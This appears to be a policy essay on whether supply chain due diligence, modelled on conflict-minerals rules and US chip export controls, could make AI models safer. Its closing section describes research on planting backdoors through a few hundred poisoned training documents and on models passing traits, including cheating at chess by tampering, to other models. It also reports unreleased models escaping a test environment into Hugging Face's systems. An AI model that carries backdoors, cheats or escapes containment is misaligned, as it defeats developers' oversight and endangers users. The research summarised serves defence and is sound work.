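# Supply Chain Due Diligence as a Way to Make AI Models Safer

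## What supply chain due diligence is, and what goes into an AI model

Supply chain due diligence is a company's continuing work to find out where its inputs come from, judge the risks they carry and act on what it learns. In the best-known example, companies check the sources of their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold because armed groups in central Africa have made money from the mines. AI models also have a supply chain, which includes chips, rented computing power, data and often a model that somebody else has already trained. Could legal duties to vet those inputs, and the firms that buy and sell them, make AI models safer before release?

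The minerals rules date from 2010, so we can see how the approach has been used in practice. That experience applies to AI only where the same mechanism operates in both, which is why the details of the minerals procedure matter.

### The five steps

The common reference is a text from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that writes voluntary standards for business. In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Supply Chains of Minerals*, written for companies that buy from war zones and other dangerous regions, the OECD (2016) defines due diligence as "an on-going, proactive and reactive process" through which companies avoid contributing to conflict and abuse. A company owes reasonable steps and good faith. It does not owe a guaranteed result. The procedure runs as follows:

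1. The company adopts a supply chain policy, writes it into contracts with suppliers, puts senior staff in charge, starts a record of who has handled the mineral and opens a channel for complaints.
2. It compares the facts of its supply chain with the policy and identifies risks. Certain red flags call for a closer look, for example when a country declares more ore than its known reserves could plausibly yield.
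3. It responds to each risk. It can keep trading while the supplier fixes the problem, suspend trade in the meantime, or leave the supplier.
4. Independent auditors examine due diligence practices at particular points in the chain.
5. The company reports in public on what it has done.

The third step requires the most judgement, and the OECD bases the response on the gravity of the harm. If there is a reasonable risk that a supplier has links to torture, forced labour or a non-state armed group, the company should suspend or end the relationship immediately. If soldiers are extorting money at a mine, the company should first agree a plan with its suppliers. If the plan brings no measurable improvement within six months, the company should halt trade for at least three months. The general rule, as summarised in the OECD's *Responsible Business Conduct* material, is that companies should leave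 a supplier only over the most serious harms, and otherwise build up enough leverage to change the supplier's conduct.

People often use "due diligence" interchangeably with traceability and certification, which are narrower. Traceability is the ability to follow a mineral back through each holder to its origin. The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *What is the difference between traceability and chain of custody?*, an industry explainer, lists the records that make this possible, such as mine certificates, transport documents and factory receipts. But even if a company traces a sack of tin ore perfectly to a mine that a militia controls, someone still has to assess that finding and respond to it.

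In the minerals trade, certification is an auditor's finding about a particular mine or smelter (a plant that turns ore into metal). The finding is usually that the site does not finance armed groups, or that it has systems to avoid doing so. A company may use the certificate as evidence, but it still has its own duty to meet. *Regulation (EU) 2017/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) holds importers individually responsible for complying with the law even if they belong to a certification scheme. The same distinctions will apply to AI. A list of the datasets used to build a model is a form of traceability, but it can make the model safer only if someone reads it and acts on it.

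### One company under the American rule

The OECD guidance is voluntary, but the United States gave it legal force through Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. Congress tried to cut off money to armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) by requiring disclosure from companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

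A company that sells laptops and has shares listed in New York would first ask whether the rule covers its product. The SEC's *Conflict Minerals* (2012) covers a laptop if it contains one of the four metals and that metal is needed to make the laptop or for it to work. This is almost certainly the case, because tantalum is used in capacitors, tin in solder and gold in circuits. The rule still applies if the company hires a contractor to assemble the laptops, provided the company has real influence over the materials. It does not cover a shop that only puts its own label on another company's generic laptop.

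The company must next conduct what the SEC calls a reasonable country-of-origin inquiry, to find out whether any of the metal came from the DRC or a country bordering it, or from scrap. The SEC prescribes no method, but the inquiry must be reasonably designed and carried out in good faith. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains that a company can rely on reasonably reliable statements that identify the plants where the ore was turned into metal and show that the metal came from elsewhere or from recycling. If the company then has no reason to suspect that the metal came from the DRC or a neighbouring country, it describes its inquiry in a short document called Form SD, files it and has no further steps to take.

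If the answers instead indicate that the metal came from central Africa, or give good reason to think it did, the company must carry out due diligence on the metal's source and chain of custody, meaning the sequence of firms that held it. It must follow a recognised framework, and in 2012 the SEC could find only one, the OECD's. If the company finds that the metal came from scrap or from another region, it still only has to file Form SD. Otherwise it must attach a Conflict Minerals Report describing what it did to trace the metal. The report is due by 31 May and covers the previous calendar year.

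The rule as adopted also required an independent auditor to give an opinion on whether the company had designed its measures in line with the framework and had described them truthfully. The audit covered only these two points, so a company could pass it without learning where its tantalum came from.

The original rule also required companies to list products they had not found to be "DRC conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance or benefit armed groups. In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that this compelled statement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. SEC staff then advised companies that they did not have to use the label, and that they needed an audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. Companies must still inquire into their minerals and publish what they find, but the rule does not forbid them to buy from any particular mine.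 The GAO counted 1,017 filings in 2023 and found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern DRC.

### Why the checks centre on smelters

A laptop maker never has to send an inspector to a Congolese mine. A Congolese official estimated for the GAO that the country has 4,000 to 5,000 mines producing these metals, many of them small and informal. The metals pass through smelters (refiners, for gold) on their way from the mines to the manufacturers that use them. Until then, ore can travel in separate lots, each with its own papers. Once a smelter has melted lots from many places together, nobody can tell from the metal where it came from.

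The European Union regulation concentrates on smelters because, according to its recitals, they are typically the last stage at which anyone can effectively collect and verify information on a mineral's origin. The regulation calls everything from the mine to the smelter "upstream" and everything after it "downstream." The OECD calls stages like smelting "control points" and directs its audits at them.

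Upstream firms record the mine, the quantity, the dates, the route and any payments to officials or armed men. Downstream firms identify the smelters in their supply chains and assess how well those smelters vet their own suppliers. Thousands of manufacturers therefore don't each have to investigate thousands of mines, but they all depend on a few audits. If a smelter accepts a false certificate, every firm downstream of it relies on false information.

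A smelter is therefore a good place to check, because much of the mineral supply passes through it and it is the last place where the relevant facts are still available. A stage in the AI supply chain might have only one of these properties.

### How the European rule differs

The European Union chose to regulate different companies and require different things of them. Its regulation, which has applied in practice since January 2021, covers firms that import ores and metals. Companies that import finished phones have no duties under it. Small importers are exempt, but the European Union set the volume thresholds so that the regulation still covers at least 95% of the imported volume of each mineral and metal. The European Commission's *Review of the functioning and effectiveness of Regulation (EU) 2017/821* (2024) reports that only 477 of the 8,286 importers identified in 2022 met the thresholds.

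Besides reporting, those importers must have a system for managing risk, with the same three options of continuing, suspending or leaving, and an independent audit of their due diligence. Importers of metal can skip the audit if they show that every smelter in their chain complies. National authorities check compliance afterwards. An American company can meet its obligations by stating honestly that it inquired and could not find out, whereas a European importer has to act on the risks it identifies.

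The American law also covers only the DRC and its neighbours, while the European one covers any area that is in armed conflict or fragile after it, as well as places with weak government and widespread, systematic violations of international law. The accompanying indicative list of these areas includes parts of Colombia, India and Myanmar.

### From chip to chatbot

A lawmaker who wanted similar duties for AI would first need to know who supplies whom. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts by running training software on huge amounts of data. Firms such as NVIDIA and AMD design the chips used for this work, and foundries manufacture them to those designs. The leading foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, relies on machines from suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML. Cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, install the chips in data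 centres and rent out the computing power, or "compute". Data suppliers such as Scale AI collect material and pay people to label it.

Developers like OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral combine these inputs into base models, which other firms adapt for particular uses. Some developers keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet, while others publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Deployers, at the end of the supply chain, are the businesses and public bodies that provide an original or adapted model to users.

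*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public map of these links. The researchers started with 36 large model providers and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, deals, investments and licences, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract pairs of connected organisations, with a description of each connection, from more than 13,000 documents. After removing duplicates and rarely mentioned names, they had 4,520 organisations and about 37,500 ties. They checked 50 relationships by hand against the original pages. Of these, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and four could not be verified because their sources could no longer be checked.

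The AI supply chain is less linear than the minerals chain, in which ore moves from mine to smelter to product. In AI, the same company often appears at several stages. For instance, a cloud provider may also train models and sell applications. Companies also invest in their customers and suppliers. NVIDIA has invested in xAI, whose Colossus system ran on 100,000 NVIDIA chips in late 2024. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, while Scale AI was also preparing training data for Google. Due diligence depends on a buyer being able to pressure a supplier or stop buying from it, which is less certain when one owns part of the other.

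Access to a model can also pass through several companies. In one chain in the dataset, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud. A rule that required OpenAI to vet only its direct customers would have covered Microsoft but not ByteDance.

### Where the AI chain narrows

If AI has an equivalent of the smelter, it should be a stage where a few firms handle most of the flow. Cen and colleagues measured this concentration using each company's share of all documented ties between companies. They report the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all shares are equal and close to 1 when one company has nearly everything. They also report the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same result.

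| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of ties held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

Compute and hardware is the most concentrated stage. It has 740 companies, but their ties are as concentrated as they would be among about 18 companies of equal size. Models come next, and data is more dispersed than either on every measure in the table, so a regulator would have a harder time finding a chokepoint in data like the smelters in mineral supply chains.

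These numbers are weaker than they look because they count reported relationships regardless of size. A press release about a small pilot project can count as much as a contract for billions of dollars of chips. Cen and colleagues think that shares based on revenue would probably show more concentration. However, their search method may overstate how central the 36 starting companies are, because every query named one of them and deals between two smaller firms were less likely to turn up. NVIDIA was on the starting list and AMD was not, which may explain part of the gap between them. TSMC was not on the list either, yet it came out as the most upstream supplier among organisations with at least 50 ties, which is hard to explain by the choice of starting companies.

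The dataset also leaves out private deals and draws mainly on English-language pages. About 80% of the ties, counted by month, are each based on a single document.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising over time, but their figures are less clear. The Gini coefficient and the share held by the top tenth of companies have both trended upward, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which indicates less concentration. All three can rise if many small firms with one or two deals join the network while the number of large firms also grows. The number of large firms matters more than the number of small ones when designing a control point, and on this evidence it may be growing.

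A narrow stage also doesn't automatically have the smelter's other advantage. A foundry knows which company ordered a chip, but the chip can change hands many times before anyone trains a model on it, and nothing in a finished model identifies the hardware used to train it. The facts that matter for safety, such as what a developer intends to train and how carefully, emerge long after the chip is made.

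### Three aims that people confuse

"Responsible AI supply chain" can refer to three quite different goals, and a duty that serves one may do nothing for the others.

One aim of due diligence is to prevent harm to the people who make AI possible. Servers contain tin, tantalum and gold, so the AI supply chain begins partly in the mines that existing rules cover. It also includes the workers who label data, sometimes for low pay or with disturbing material. These are serious reasons for due diligence, and the closest to what the OECD had in mind, but they have little to do with how a model behaves. A model trained on chips free of conflict minerals can help with a cyberattack just as well as one trained on any other chips. Better conditions for data workers might lead to more careful labels, though that would be a side effect.

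A different goal is to keep hazardous components out of the model, such as a dataset that somebody has tampered with or a base model with a hidden flaw that every adapted version inherits. The buyer looks upstream, as in minerals, but a corrupted dataset carries its harm into the product, whereas ore from a militia's mine makes good solder and the harm stays at the mine. The buyer of a dataset or base model therefore has a selfish reason to check it, and at least some chance of finding the problem by testing it. Unlike ore, an open-weight model can be copied by anyone without limit, so a supplier who discovers a flaw later cannot recall every copy.

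A security breach at one supplier can affect many AI developers. According to news reports that Cen and colleagues collected, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers to download. An intruder there could in principle alter files that many developers go on to use.

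The remaining goal is to deny inputs to developers who act unsafely. A chipmaker or cloud provider would find out who its customers are and what they plan to do, and would refuse or cut off those who posed too great a danger. Only this goal and that of excluding hazardous components directly concern model safety.

Denying compute to a reckless AI developer resembles the minerals rules, which were meant to cut off money to armed groups, except that a chipmaker would refuse to sell to a customer, whereas a laptop maker refuses to buy from a supplier. The OECD wants companies to stay with most troubled suppliers and help them improve, but a seller dealing with a reckless developer may have few options besides refusal. Refusal can make a model safer only if the seller can tell what the customer will do with the compute and the customer can't easily get it from someone else.

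## The case for duties on chipmakers and cloud providers

Advocates of duties on chipmakers and cloud providers argue that sellers of compute can more easily single out a reckless developer, and enforce a refusal to supply it, than sellers of data, software or trained models can.

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can easily copy it, and nobody can count the copies. A chip is a physical object, so a seller can withhold it from one buyer and sell it to another. Officials can count chips and compare their speeds. Thousands of chips working together also need a large building and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Very few companies can make the best chips, which fits the finding by Cen and colleagues that compute is the most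 concentrated stage of the AI supply chain.

The link to safety also depends on the most capable models taking the most compute to train. If dangerous abilities appear first in the largest training runs, regulators can concentrate on the few companies that can afford such runs, all of which have to buy or rent chips. Sastry and colleagues think that governments could use this dependence to see who is training large models, steer compute towards beneficial work, and enforce rules against irresponsible developers. They would exclude small users from such controls, and they warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

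The United States has already imposed duties of this kind on suppliers, although its aim was to keep advanced AI from China and other rivals. Its rules show what a chipmaker or data centre operator can reasonably find out about a customer.

### How a foundry decides whether a chip is restricted

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology. But a foundry often had to rely on the designer to say how powerful a finished chip would be. In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a warning sign. A product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory used in AI chips, probably needed a licence, whatever the designer said.

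BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this wasn't enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limit. A customer could order a chip just below that count and hire another firm to package it into a more powerful product. Contracts could bar the foundry from analysing the design file, and the analysis might have been inconclusive anyway. Buyers also used intermediaries and shell companies to hide their identities. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that US rules barred TSMC from supplying.

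BIS responded in January 2025 with what people in the industry call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It uses a rebuttable presumption, which means that the foundry must treat a chip as restricted until it has a recognised reason not to. For each order, the foundry works through these questions:

1. How will it make the chip? If it uses a manufacturing process at the "16/14 nanometer node" or a finer one, or a transistor design that is not flat, the presumption applies. The foundry must treat the chip as a restricted AI chip for data centres.
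2. Who designed it? The presumption falls away if BIS has approved the designer. The first list had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. It also falls away for an "authorised" designer. Until 13 April 2026, this could be any designer based in Taiwan or a country in one of two favoured groups, provided that it had no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country and agreed to supply information for the foundry's reports. After that date, a designer that met these conditions also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status would lapse 180 days after it applied.
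3. If the designer has neither status, how many transistors will the finished product contain? A foundry that does its own packaging, outside China and the other listed countries, can certify that the number is below 30 billion. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
4. If another company does the packaging, has BIS approved that company? An approved packager can certify the transistor count instead.

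If none of these routes is open, the foundry has to follow all the licensing rules for a restricted chip.

The foundry must also vet authorised designers and report on them to BIS every quarter, listing the chips and quantities sold. The vetting form covers whether the company is legitimate, whether it or anyone else in the transaction is on a government screening list, and whether there are other warning signs, such as a freight-forwarding firm as the final destination or someone paying far too much. If any answer raises a concern, the foundry must investigate before it goes ahead.

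BIS gave much the same reason for choosing foundries as the OECD gave for choosing smelters. Only a few companies can make these chips, and they deal with many more designers and packagers. BIS also based the rule on facts that suppliers can check. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packager, but it may have to guess at a chip's performance because the design is confidential. Because the rule relies on these facts instead of performance, it initially catches many harmless chips, which is why it needs so many ways to exempt them.

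The rule of 19 November 2026 closed some of those exits. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a Korean electronics newspaper, reports that smaller designers without approval had mainly relied on the two routes based on transistor counts. Those routes are now closed to designers that are located or have their ultimate parent in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers now have to qualify through their own status with the US government, and can no longer rely on a certificate from the foundry or any of the 24 approved packagers.

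### Counting chips that a customer rents

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS held that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, a position it repeated in 2014. Under this reading, a company could rent out a chip without exporting it, because the chip itself did not cross a border.

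BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap by attaching conditions to the chips. A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company's nationality depends on where its headquarters or ultimate parent is, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia is covered. The rule also covers indirect access, such as through a reseller. BIS decides on licences case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or posts to show people.

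The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later begins to provide enough compute to such companies, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must obtain a licence. Data centres that were already doing so on 19 November had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

US export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness when a seller has deliberately avoided learning the facts, so suppliers can't protect themselves by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns them directly and indirectly.

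Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for "significant" compute as an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An NVIDIA H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, which is also about 15,800 each.

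A data centre would pass the threshold with roughly 760 H100s (12,000,000 divided by 15,800), which fill 95 standard eight-chip servers. NVIDIA's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so has a TPP of about 36,000. A data centre would need 334 of those, in 42 servers.

The American threshold, equivalent to about 760 H100s, is very low by the standards of the leading developers. The 100,000 NVIDIA chips in xAI's Colossus system would exceed it more than 130 times over even if all of them were H100s. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The American threshold therefore covers customers well below the frontier. But because it measures capacity, a customer that uses the chips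 for a week counts the same as one that uses them for a year.

A supplier must add up the compute at "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources and work as one. Otherwise a provider could put 700 H100s in each of several buildings and stay under the limit at every site. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the compute for customers from the listed countries separate. Some providers may well reorganise their networks to stay under the limit, but this would hamper customers who want to train one large model, because that requires chips to work closely together.

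### What a cloud provider knows

The idea that cloud providers should vet their customers predates the November rule. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, took it from banking, where the law requires banks to verify their clients' identities. They proposed that the US government require compute providers to do the same for customers above a compute threshold, keep records, and report high-risk cases. They saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud provider can limit a customer's compute and suspend access at any time, while a chipmaker loses control of a chip once it is sold.

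*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) describes four jobs for compute providers: securing the systems they host, keeping records for regulators, verifying what customers are doing, and acting against customers who break the rules. In this scheme, a public authority sets the rules and the provider acts as an intermediary, applying them because it already has a contract with the customer and can cut off the customer's access.

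In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines. It would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The November 2026 rule now gives many data centres a reason to check who owns their customers, but its purpose is much narrower, and an American start-up could rent 10,000 chips for a dangerously careless project without triggering it.

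A cloud provider can verify a customer's name, address and means of payment. It can also investigate who ultimately owns the customer, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), another law-firm note, recommends that exporters do. It knows how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long. It may also be able to recognise a large training run from the pattern of use, because training tends to keep many chips busy together for weeks with heavy traffic between them, while a chatbot's load varies with how many people are using it.

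But the provider can't tell from any of this information whether the model is safe. Cloud providers don't normally read their customers' data or code, and customers with trade secrets or personal data have good reasons to insist on that. Even a provider with a complete copy of a model couldn't determine from the parameters alone whether it would deceive its users or help someone make a weapon; someone has to test it. A customer's stated plans may also be false or change partway through, and the provider may not be able to tell from a training run whether the developer tested its previous model carefully or not at all.

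A further problem is that some of the biggest developers are their own suppliers. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud business and trains the Gemini models. If Google's cloud division had a legal duty to vet Google's AI researchers, no independent seller would be involved. A duty on foundries would solve part of this problem, since Google still needs someone to manufacture its chips. However, BIS's list of approved designers includes Google's parent Alphabet, along with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. BIS approved them because it trusts them not to send chips to China, which is unrelated to how carefully they train their models.

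### What a safety duty would add

The stated purpose of the American rules is national security. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the two January 2025 rules as working together to close off China's access to advanced computing.

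Export controls have a different purpose from model-safety rules, which would place different conditions on chip sales. Since January 2026, BIS (2026) has been willing to consider case by case the sale to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as NVIDIA's H200. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a summary of that rule, exporters must show that the sales will not delay orders from American customers. The conditions also include know-your-customer checks and lists of remote users. A regulator concerned with model safety would want to know what those users intended to train and how they would test it, and would ask American customers the same questions.

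*Governing Through the Cloud* describes most of what such a duty would need, because it proposes that cloud providers verify customers' conduct and enforce the rules. A law could require any developer above a compute threshold to publish a safety framework stating which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a framework of this kind. The cloud provider would then ask for proof of compliance before allocating a large block of chips, report the allocation to the regulator, and suspend access if the regulator told it to. The provider would not have to judge the model itself, much as a laptop maker relies on an auditor to check the smelter that processes its minerals.

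Making access to compute depend on evaluations creates a timing problem, because nobody can evaluate a model that doesn't exist yet. Before a training run, the provider could check only the developer's plans and the results for its earlier models. Tests during training could determine whether the run continued, and tests at the end could determine whether the developer got the compute to offer the model to millions of people. That last check would work for a model that stays on the provider's machines, but it would do little about an open-weight model, which other people can run on their own hardware.

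O'Keefe (2024) applies the same principle to countries in *Chips for Peace*. He proposes that the United States and its allies, which dominate the supply of advanced chips, should regulate the safety of frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that do the same, and coordinate to keep countries outside the arrangement from undercutting it. Under a purely national duty, a developer refused compute in one country could go to another. O'Keefe's proposal would address this problem, but it needs much more international agreement than the American rules have required so far.

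The United States has come close to conditional access before. In 2024 it created a scheme that let approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country would have to give assurances that the technology would be "safe and secure". BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, expanded the scheme. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law summary, describes the framework as offering large clusters of chips to those willing to adopt "certain safety and security mitigations." The measures were mostly meant to prevent theft and diversion, and they did not test how models behave. But they show that a government can make access to compute depend on a customer's practices as well as its nationality.

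BIS never enforced the 2025 framework, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it. The investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) notes that the repeal also ended the data-centre approval scheme. The US government currently asks suppliers a good deal about who owns their customers but nothing about whether those customers build AI carefully.

### Do thresholds go out of date?

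Any duty that begins at a fixed amount of compute faces the objection that developers keep learning to do more with less. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. This was unusually fast, since the average rate would have produced a drop of about 47-fold.

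If a model with some dangerous ability needs 760 H100s today, and the compute it needs falls as quickly as the costs in Epoch AI's example, a developer would need 58 chips after one year and fewer than five after two. No cloud provider could treat every customer with five chips as a potential threat. This calculation assumes more than we know, because Epoch AI's example measures the cost of running a model, and the cost of training one may fall at a different rate. Some of the saving also comes from cheaper chips, and a threshold in TPP already allows for faster chips. But even a slower decline would make a fixed threshold steadily less useful for controlling an ability that already exists.

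BIS's own record partly supports the objection. A year after its first chip controls, BIS had to extend them because it had learned that other chips were nearly as good for training. It used 50 billion transistors as a warning sign for about 15 months before deciding that the number was too high. Hooker goes further in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for such thresholds to work well.

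Defenders reply that efficiency helps the largest developers too. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that as training becomes more efficient, more people can build a model of a given quality, but a company with a huge amount of compute can use the same improvements to build a better one. The newest abilities should therefore continue to appear first at companies with the most compute. A compute threshold still identifies the right companies if the aim is to make developers test a new kind of model before anyone else has one.

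This is a good reply, but it supports a narrower claim than advocates sometimes make. Compute duties could give a regulator early notice of new abilities and some leverage over the first companies to develop them, but they could not keep those abilities rare. Egan and Heim anticipated part of this difficulty by calling for a threshold that changes over time, although it isn't obvious whether it should rise or fall. If a regulator raises the threshold to follow the frontier, it stops checking developers who are reaching last year's dangerous abilities. If it lowers the threshold to keep checking them, the duty soon covers ordinary businesses and universities.

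Frontier training currently uses so many chips that a safety threshold could be 50 times as high as the one in the November rule and still apply to a cluster of 40,000 H100s. The companies behind such clusters are few enough for a regulator to know by name, and a provider could easily recognise them. Deciding what these companies must prove before they get the chips would be the hard part.

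## The case for tracing data and base models

Checks on chipmakers and cloud providers can show who is training a large model but reveal very little about what goes into it. Other proposals would have developers trace the datasets and earlier models they build on.

The argument starts from the claim that some hazards enter a model through the data or base model used to build it, for example when somebody plants malicious text in the training data. Tests of the finished model can miss such a hazard because the model may behave normally until a particular situation triggers it. A record of where the data and base model came from would therefore provide safety information that testing does not.

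Good experimental evidence supports the claims about hazards and testing. The conclusion about records is less certain, because it assumes that someone has kept a truthful record detailed enough to identify the hazard.

### Poisoned documents

Poisoning a model means planting material in its training data that changes how it behaves. Large language models learn mostly from public web pages, which almost anyone can write or edit. Earlier experiments assumed an attacker would control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text to plant.

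Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough to create a backdoor in models of different sizes. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, and the intended behaviour here was producing gibberish. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, as is normal. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

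A hundred poisoned documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or fewer than two words in a million.

The team also tried a more dangerous backdoor. They fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained it further on a smaller dataset), so that it would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have seen nothing unusual.

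These experiments support both claims, within limits. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors. More complicated behaviours may also need more documents. Today's largest open-weight models have over 200 times as many parameters as the biggest model in the study.

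It is less clear that a record would have helped. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model would have trained on about 155 million documents. A developer could keep a perfect record of the websites they came from and still not know that 250 of the documents were malicious. The record becomes useful once somebody else finds the problem. When researchers found child abuse images in the public dataset LAION-5B, for example, developers with such records could check whether they had used the same material.

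### Traits that pass between models

Developers also train models on text generated by other models. Fortune (2026) reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. A developer might try to vet such synthetic data by reading it.

Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pass a trait to another model through training data that never mentions it. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answers that contained anything else and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls. The trait transferred when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

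A fondness for owls is harmless, so Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried the same approach with traits closer to real safety problems:

- They trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name, which the teachers did 95.5% of the time. Students that saw only the teachers' number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names.
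- They steered another teacher to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the habit.

No one could detect French or chess by reading a list of numbers. However, in both experiments the students learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to possible next words or digits, which carry much more information than the finished text. Companies that buy synthetic text will usually get only the text. When the researchers gave a student only the text, the French backdoor needed a dataset 50 times as large, and it appeared in just 8.5% of the relevant answers at the end of training.

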